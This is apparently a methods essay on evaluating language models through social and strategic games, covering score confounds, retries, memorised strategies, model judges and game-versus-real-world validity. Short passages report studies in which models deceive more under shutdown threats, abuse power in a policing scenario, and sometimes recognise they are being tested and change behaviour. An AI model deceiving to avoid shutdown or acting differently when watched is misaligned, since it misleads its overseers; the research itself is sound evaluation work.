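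*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* (2025) estimates the two abilities separately for two-player games. One part of its statistical model predicts whether a match will end early through a timeout or repeated invalid moves. The other predicts a win, draw or loss if the match reaches a proper end. Both parts describe every AI model and every game with the same small set of skills, so results in one game help to predict results in another that draws on similar skills. The paper fits the statistical model to about 38,000 matches from TextArena, covering 57 AI models and 30 games, with some human players included.

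The win rate in completed games can still mislead, because these games aren't a random sample. On Game Arena, for example, the weaker chess models often made illegal moves in positions that were already going badly. If those games count only as illegal-move failures and not as losses, the model's win rate in the remaining games overstates how well it plays chess.

The estimated skills also help predict how well a model does outside games, for example at solving maths problems. This is good evidence that game results reflect more than luck or a particular set of opponents. It also suggests that the games partly measure general reasoning ability, since solving a maths problem doesn't require working out what anybody else wants or believes.

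## Checking what a score shows

A model can score well in a social game without being good at working out what others want. Its opponents may have kept breaking the rules, or it may simply do well at most things. It may have learned one narrow skill or remembered published advice about a famous game. If another model labelled the transcripts, the labels may be wrong. Even a score that does reflect social modelling may poorly predict how the model behaves outside games.

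### When other players break the rules

The organisers of *MINDGAMES* audited their own competition, which was part of the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and published the results in May 2026. In all, 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. Errors became less common between the open stage and the final, but two of the four games still had many:

| Game | Games in the final | Games with an error, open stage | Games with an error, final | Most common error in the final |
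|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | 0% | None recorded |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 16.5% | 8.5% | Wrongly formatted move |
| Codenames | 879 | 85.4% | 38.6% | Illegal clue |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 77.9% | 50.3% | Invalid move |

The top small-model agent in Secret Mafia, from the team RLGaming, made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. Seven agents qualified in this division and each game has six seats, so an unreliable agent took part in almost every game. One of the seven made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

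Most of these errors didn't end the game, but in 61 of the RLGaming agent's 130 games, another player made one that did. The agent won 95 of the 130. If it won all 61 games with a fatal error, it won only 34 of the other 69, or 49%. If the fatal errors didn't affect its chances, it won about 73% of the other 69. Its overall win rate is 73% in both cases.

Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a full game takes 8 to 12, so the players had hardly begun to accuse or deceive one another. An agent can rise in the ranking by staying in the game while others drop out, which the organisers call an *error-survival confound*.

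As a rule of thumb, the organisers suggest that a ranking mainly reflects how well agents survive other players' failures when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the median game that ends early does so before half its expected length. Secret Mafia meets both conditions. Codenames meets only the first, because its failures come later relative to the length of a game, and the organisers interpret its ranking as a mixture of skill and rule-following.

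The organisers drew this rule from the same four games, so nobody knows how well the 30% limit works elsewhere. A low error rate for a whole game can also hide a badly distorted result for one agent. Colonel Blotto passes the test easily, yet the fourth-placed small-model agent won about 73 of its 183 matches, 71 of them by forfeit, and only about 2 of its 112 error-free matches. The forfeits apparently all came from one opponent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 matches. An evaluator should therefore look at error-free games separately for each agent.

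### Default moves, retries and forfeits

The prisoner's dilemma has no recorded errors partly because the software records "cooperate" whenever it can't read a choice. An agent whose replies are all unreadable would look like a perfect cooperator. An opponent that always defects would earn 5 points a round against it and might seem to have spotted a trusting partner.

Evaluators handle illegal moves in very different ways:

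| Game | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES* | The software enters "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto in *MINDGAMES* | One retry, then the agent loses |
| Codenames in *MINDGAMES* | An illegal clue ends the game at once |
| Secret Mafia in *MINDGAMES* | One retry for a vote, then the player is out; the software silently corrects the Detective and Doctor |
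| Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues | A retry, then the unit holds its position |
| *SPIN-Bench* | Up to ten retries, then the model loses |

The number of retries allowed after an illegal move can affect a score more than the quality of play. Suppose each attempt at a move has an independent 10% chance of being illegal, and the model has to make 40 moves in a game. If the first illegal move loses, the model gets through only 1.5% of games without forfeiting. With one retry per move it gets through 67%, and with three retries 99.6%. In practice, retries help less, because a model that has misread the board will probably misread it again.

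Default moves can also mislead the other players. When Duffy and colleagues' software makes a Diplomacy unit hold by default, an ally that was expecting support may conclude that the model has betrayed it. Discarding games can hide failures. *MINDGAMES* doesn't log games that end in a timeout, so the public data can't be used to work out how often slow agents failed.

The harness should save the model's original reply alongside any move it substitutes. *MINDGAMES* recommends separating clean games from affected ones and reporting each agent's own forfeits and its opponents' forfeits next to its rating. Clean games aren't a random sample, so it also helps to replay part of the schedule with the legal moves listed in the prompt. If the ranking changes, rule-following accounted for some of the original ranking.

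### General ability

Duffy and colleagues compared 12 models' Diplomacy scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chat replies, and found a correlation of 0.65. They take this as a sign that their benchmark ranks models sensibly, which is reasonable, since a model that reads and plans badly ought to struggle at Diplomacy. But if the correlation were close to 1, the game scores would add little information to the chat ranking.

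With only 12 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.89. The exceptions are also hard to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest chat rating of the 12 but came sixth at Diplomacy, ahead of Qwen3-235B, which had the fourth-highest chat rating. Llama may negotiate better or write more accurate orders, or the gap may be due to chance, since the margins of error on their Diplomacy scores overlap.

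To show that a game measures something social, an evaluator can check whether it predicts another social result better than general ability does. Write G for the game score, A for general ability and S for the other result, such as how well each model negotiates with people. The correlation between G and S that remains after allowing for A is

$$r_{GS\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GS} - r_{GA}\,r_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{SA}^2)}}$$

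Suppose general ability correlates 0.8 with game scores and 0.7 with negotiation results. If general ability were all they had in common, game scores and negotiation results would correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they correlate 0.75 instead, the partial correlation controlling for general ability is 0.44, so the game score helps predict negotiation results beyond what general ability predicts.

The best evidence so far comes from He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, who had ten models play 22 social games against one another. They compared the results with tests such as MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge and reasoning, and FANToM, which asks what the people in a conversation know and believe. These are rank correlations across the ten models:

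| Result in the games | With MMLU-Pro | With FANToM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Simple repeated games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Economic games, such as bargaining | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Keeping the secret word out of clues in Chameleon | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Keeping the secret location out of discussion in Spyfall | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.91 |

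(The range in the last two rows covers both games and a second knowledge test, GPQA.)

Ratings in hidden-role games correlate about equally with both kinds of test, so we can't tell from them which ability is responsible. Keeping secrets seems more distinct from general knowledge, but with only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.86, so its difference from 0.85 could easily be chance. The economic rating is based on only two competitive games and is less repeatable than most of the others. None of the ten is a leading model as of late 2026.

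A specific measure like secret-keeping is still useful because it shows where a model goes wrong. In Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Those who know it each give a clue meant to show that they know the word without revealing it. GPT-5-mini never gave the word as a clue, but in 70% of games it said the word in the discussion afterwards while explaining how the clues fitted. When the word had been said, a caught Chameleon guessed it correctly 63% of the time, compared with 15% when nobody had said it.

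Comparison with single-player games can help show whether a score reflects social skill. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports that scores at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlate strongly with maths and coding tests across eight models. If a negotiation game ranked models in the same order as Sokoban, it would be hard to argue that the ranking reflected negotiating skill. However, a model can be good at general reasoning without being good at modelling other players. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones when analysis alone reveals the best move, but struggled to infer and adapt to opponents' strategies. As with the maths predictions from the TextArena data, a link with general ability is evidence that a score isn't just noise, but not that it measures social skill.

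### Narrow skill

One *MINDGAMES* team entered a network that isn't a language model and has 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the small language models in the same contest. During training, two language models proposed moves, and the team tested those moves by continuing the game from each one. The team then trained a teacher model on the results, and the network learned to imitate its moves. In the team's own tests, the network won 78.4% of 1,000 games of Colonel Blotto. In a separate test against language-model opponents, it won 55.6%.

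In this version of Colonel Blotto, each player divides all 20 troops among three battlefields, which allows only 231 possible allocations. The network receives a summary of its opponent's behaviour, so it may model its opponent in the narrow sense of adjusting to that opponent's habits. But a player can evidently win without understanding language or what a colleague wants, so a language model's success at the game is weak evidence of any broader ability.

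To check whether a winning model uses information about its opponent, the evaluator can replace the record of that opponent's moves with a different opponent's record. If the win rate stays the same, the model probably has a good all-purpose strategy.

A model can sometimes score well through a simple habit, without modelling the other players. In Sheriff of Nottingham, one of the *SocialGym* games, merchants declare what is in their bags and may bribe the sheriff not to look. Of the bags that came with a bribe, 85% held contraband, compared with 29% of the others. Qwen3-1.7B came last of the ten models overall but first in this game. As sheriff, it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, while GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% and usually took the money. Qwen may have treated bribes as a sign of contraband, but a sheriff who inspects nearly every bag would also catch most smugglers.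 Comparing how often it inspected bags with and without a bribe would help to distinguish these explanations.

Another check is whether an improvement carries over to other games. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini played practice games against itself and wrote a strategy guide for its own use. A guide based on Werewolf raised its win rate as the werewolves from 37% to 67%. It also wrote guides for three hidden-role games, each based only on the other two, but these didn't clearly improve its results. Qwen3-32B got worse with such guides. The models seem to have learned mostly about the particular game they practised.

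### Familiar games

People have written a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, Diplomacy and Werewolf, and language models have probably been trained on much of it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) objects to familiar games partly because a model playing them may be repeating advice from a strategy guide.

Some researchers disguise the game to make recall less likely. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt never names the game or mentions prison, and the choices are "blue" and "yellow". *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* describes a similar recoding of rock, paper and scissors. To measure how much recall there would have been without the disguise, the evaluator also has to run the familiar version and compare the two.

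*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares two conditions with the same payoffs and the same record of past moves. In one, the model plays an ordinary repeated game. In the other, it acts as a chief executive making financial decisions.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,535 realistic scenarios with the structure of simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. The game can still be recognisable in a realistic story. Two people sorted 30 of the scenarios into six types of game from the text, without a table of payoffs, and agreed on 26. A model trained on text about these games might recognise them too.

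Changing the payoffs is a stronger test because it can make the remembered answer wrong. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects alone earns 5 points. Suppose the evaluator lowers this to 2 and keeps everything else the same, including the name:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Model defects | 2 | 1 |

Defecting no longer always earns more than cooperating, so the best choice depends on what the model expects its partner to do. A model that still calls defection the dominant choice is repeating the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma.

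Olson and colleagues tried something similar in *LieCraft*, a hidden-role game they invented so that models couldn't have read about it. Before each mission, each of the five players secretly chooses to cooperate or to be a "defector" who sabotages it. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which choices are best, and it had little effect on how often most models defected. Multiplying only the reward for correctly accusing a defector makes defection riskier, and this had a larger effect on some models. We would expect these results if the models were responding to the incentives.

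Payne and Alloui-Cros give three reasons to think that the models in their prisoner's dilemma tournaments were reasoning rather than reciting. The models met new opponents and situations, they had different styles of play, and their written explanations showed them adapting to patterns. The first two reasons don't rule out recitation, because a player can use tit for tat against any new opponent without reasoning about that opponent, and two models may have different styles because they absorbed different advice. The change in Gemini's play when matches became shorter is better evidence, though textbooks also give advice about match length.

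A renamed game can also be harder to follow. If a model does worse under new names, the evaluator should ask it a few simple questions about the rules, such as what each player earns if one picks blue and the other yellow. A model that gets these wrong may not have understood the renamed game, so its lower score doesn't show that it had relied on memory.

### Model judges

Software can identify the winner from the game record, but deciding whether a message is a promise or a lie takes judgement, and evaluators often use a language model for this. How well the model's labels match people's varies a lot. Olson and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort messages by type of deception, and its labels closely matched those of people who labelled 100 cases without seeing its answers (Cohen's kappa above 0.8). In Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy study, only about half of the broken commitments that its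 software flagged were real.

The second task is harder partly because broken commitments are rare. Suppose 2% of messages contain a lie, and a judge catches 90% of the lies but also flags 5% of honest messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49. It labels about 95% of messages correctly, yet nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong, and the measured lying rate is 6.7% instead of 2%. An evaluator should therefore report how many flagged cases people confirm and how many real cases the judge misses, as well as overall agreement.

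It also matters what a judge has been compared with. Duffy and colleagues, for example, compared their promise judge only with other runs of the same model. In *SocialGym*, a model judge rated how well each player had done, and its ratings matched the game results in 92.5% of comparisons between two players. This supports using the judge to identify winners, though the game's rules already do that. A transcript often makes the winner obvious, so the result doesn't show that people would agree with the judge about a player's honesty or skill.

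Errors do the most harm when they affect some models more than others. If a judge counts suggestions as promises, a model that makes many suggestions will appear to break promises more often than one that makes few. The evaluator can check for this by having people label the same number of messages from each model, without knowing which model wrote them.

### Play and conduct outside games

Olson and colleagues also object that players treat familiar games as a separate world. Writers on game design call this the "magic circle", within which ordinary social rules don't apply. People who lie in Werewolf aren't usually dishonest, since lying is part of the game, and a model that lies there may just be playing properly. A model's refusal to lie in a game also doesn't show that it would be honest elsewhere.

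*LieCraft* tests how much the setting matters by using the same rules with ten different stories. Players may be heroes on a fantasy quest, for example, or insurance staff deciding whether to approve claims fairly or deny them for profit. Here is how often four of the 12 models chose to cooperate:

| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Policing | Average of all ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
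| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |

A test that used only the fantasy story would have made Qwen2.5 look far more willing to deceive than it was in the realistic stories. Gemma3-27B cooperated in the fantasy but abused its power when it played a police officer. So an evaluator can't correct for the game setting by assuming that every model behaves better outside it. All ten versions still had rules and points, so even the policing results may not predict what a model would do in real police work. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

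What a model is told about losing can matter as much as the story. *Lying to Win* (2026) reports no deception under its game's basic instructions and almost none when the prompt explained what losing meant. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 27% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. Quoting only one of these conditions would misrepresent Gemini and Qwen.

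A model may also behave well because it realises that someone is testing it. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten models in their realistic scenarios. It found signs that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour in only 0.34% of samples. The low rate is reassuring, but it only covers suspicions that the models wrote down. In Diplomacy or Werewolf, every model knows that it is playing a game.

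People's behaviour in games depends on small details too. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) gives the example of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. People are less generous if the rules also let them take money. Similarly, *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) argues that in simulated markets, the environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agent.

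The main argument for games is that they allow controlled comparisons. He and colleagues point out that the rules settle every result, so nobody has to rely on a judge's impression, and that every model can play every role against the same opponents. A real customer could hardly negotiate the same purchase with 20 models. Games also let evaluators study betrayal without anybody getting hurt. But He and colleagues acknowledge that building trust or resolving a disagreement often has no clear winner, and that their results don't establish how models would deal with people.

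Games can show what a model is able to do under known conditions, but showing how it behaves in a job takes evidence from a setting closer to that job. Studies that compare models' game results with their results in real negotiations or teamwork are hard to find. To run one, an evaluator could have several models play a bargaining game and also negotiate real purchases with people, then check whether game scores predict the results of those purchases better than general ability alone.

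Such a study would need many models, not just many negotiations. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 40, the interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.77, provided the models aren't near-copies of one another.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim about a model | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It outplays its opponents | Results in error-free games, with forfeits by each side | Counting opponents' forfeits as skill |
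| It predicts others and adapts | Separate records of predictions and moves, against varied and unfamiliar opponents | Relying on wins against one fixed opponent |
| It negotiates well | Its own gain and the joint gain, including failed negotiations | Looking only at completed deals |
| It is bad at deceiving | Poor results even when it has permission to lie | Treating reluctance as inability |
| It plans ahead | Choices that change sensibly with the time remaining | Assuming that a win in a long game shows foresight |
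| Its score reflects social ability | Prediction of another social result beyond what general ability predicts | Citing a correlation with a chat ranking as proof |
| It reasons about the game instead of reciting | Similar play under new names, and different play when the payoffs change | Renaming the game without running the original |
| It breaks more promises than another model | Human labels on a sample from both models | Checking a judge only against itself |
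| It would behave the same way at work | Tests in realistic settings, then with people | Treating a lie in Werewolf as a sign of dishonesty |
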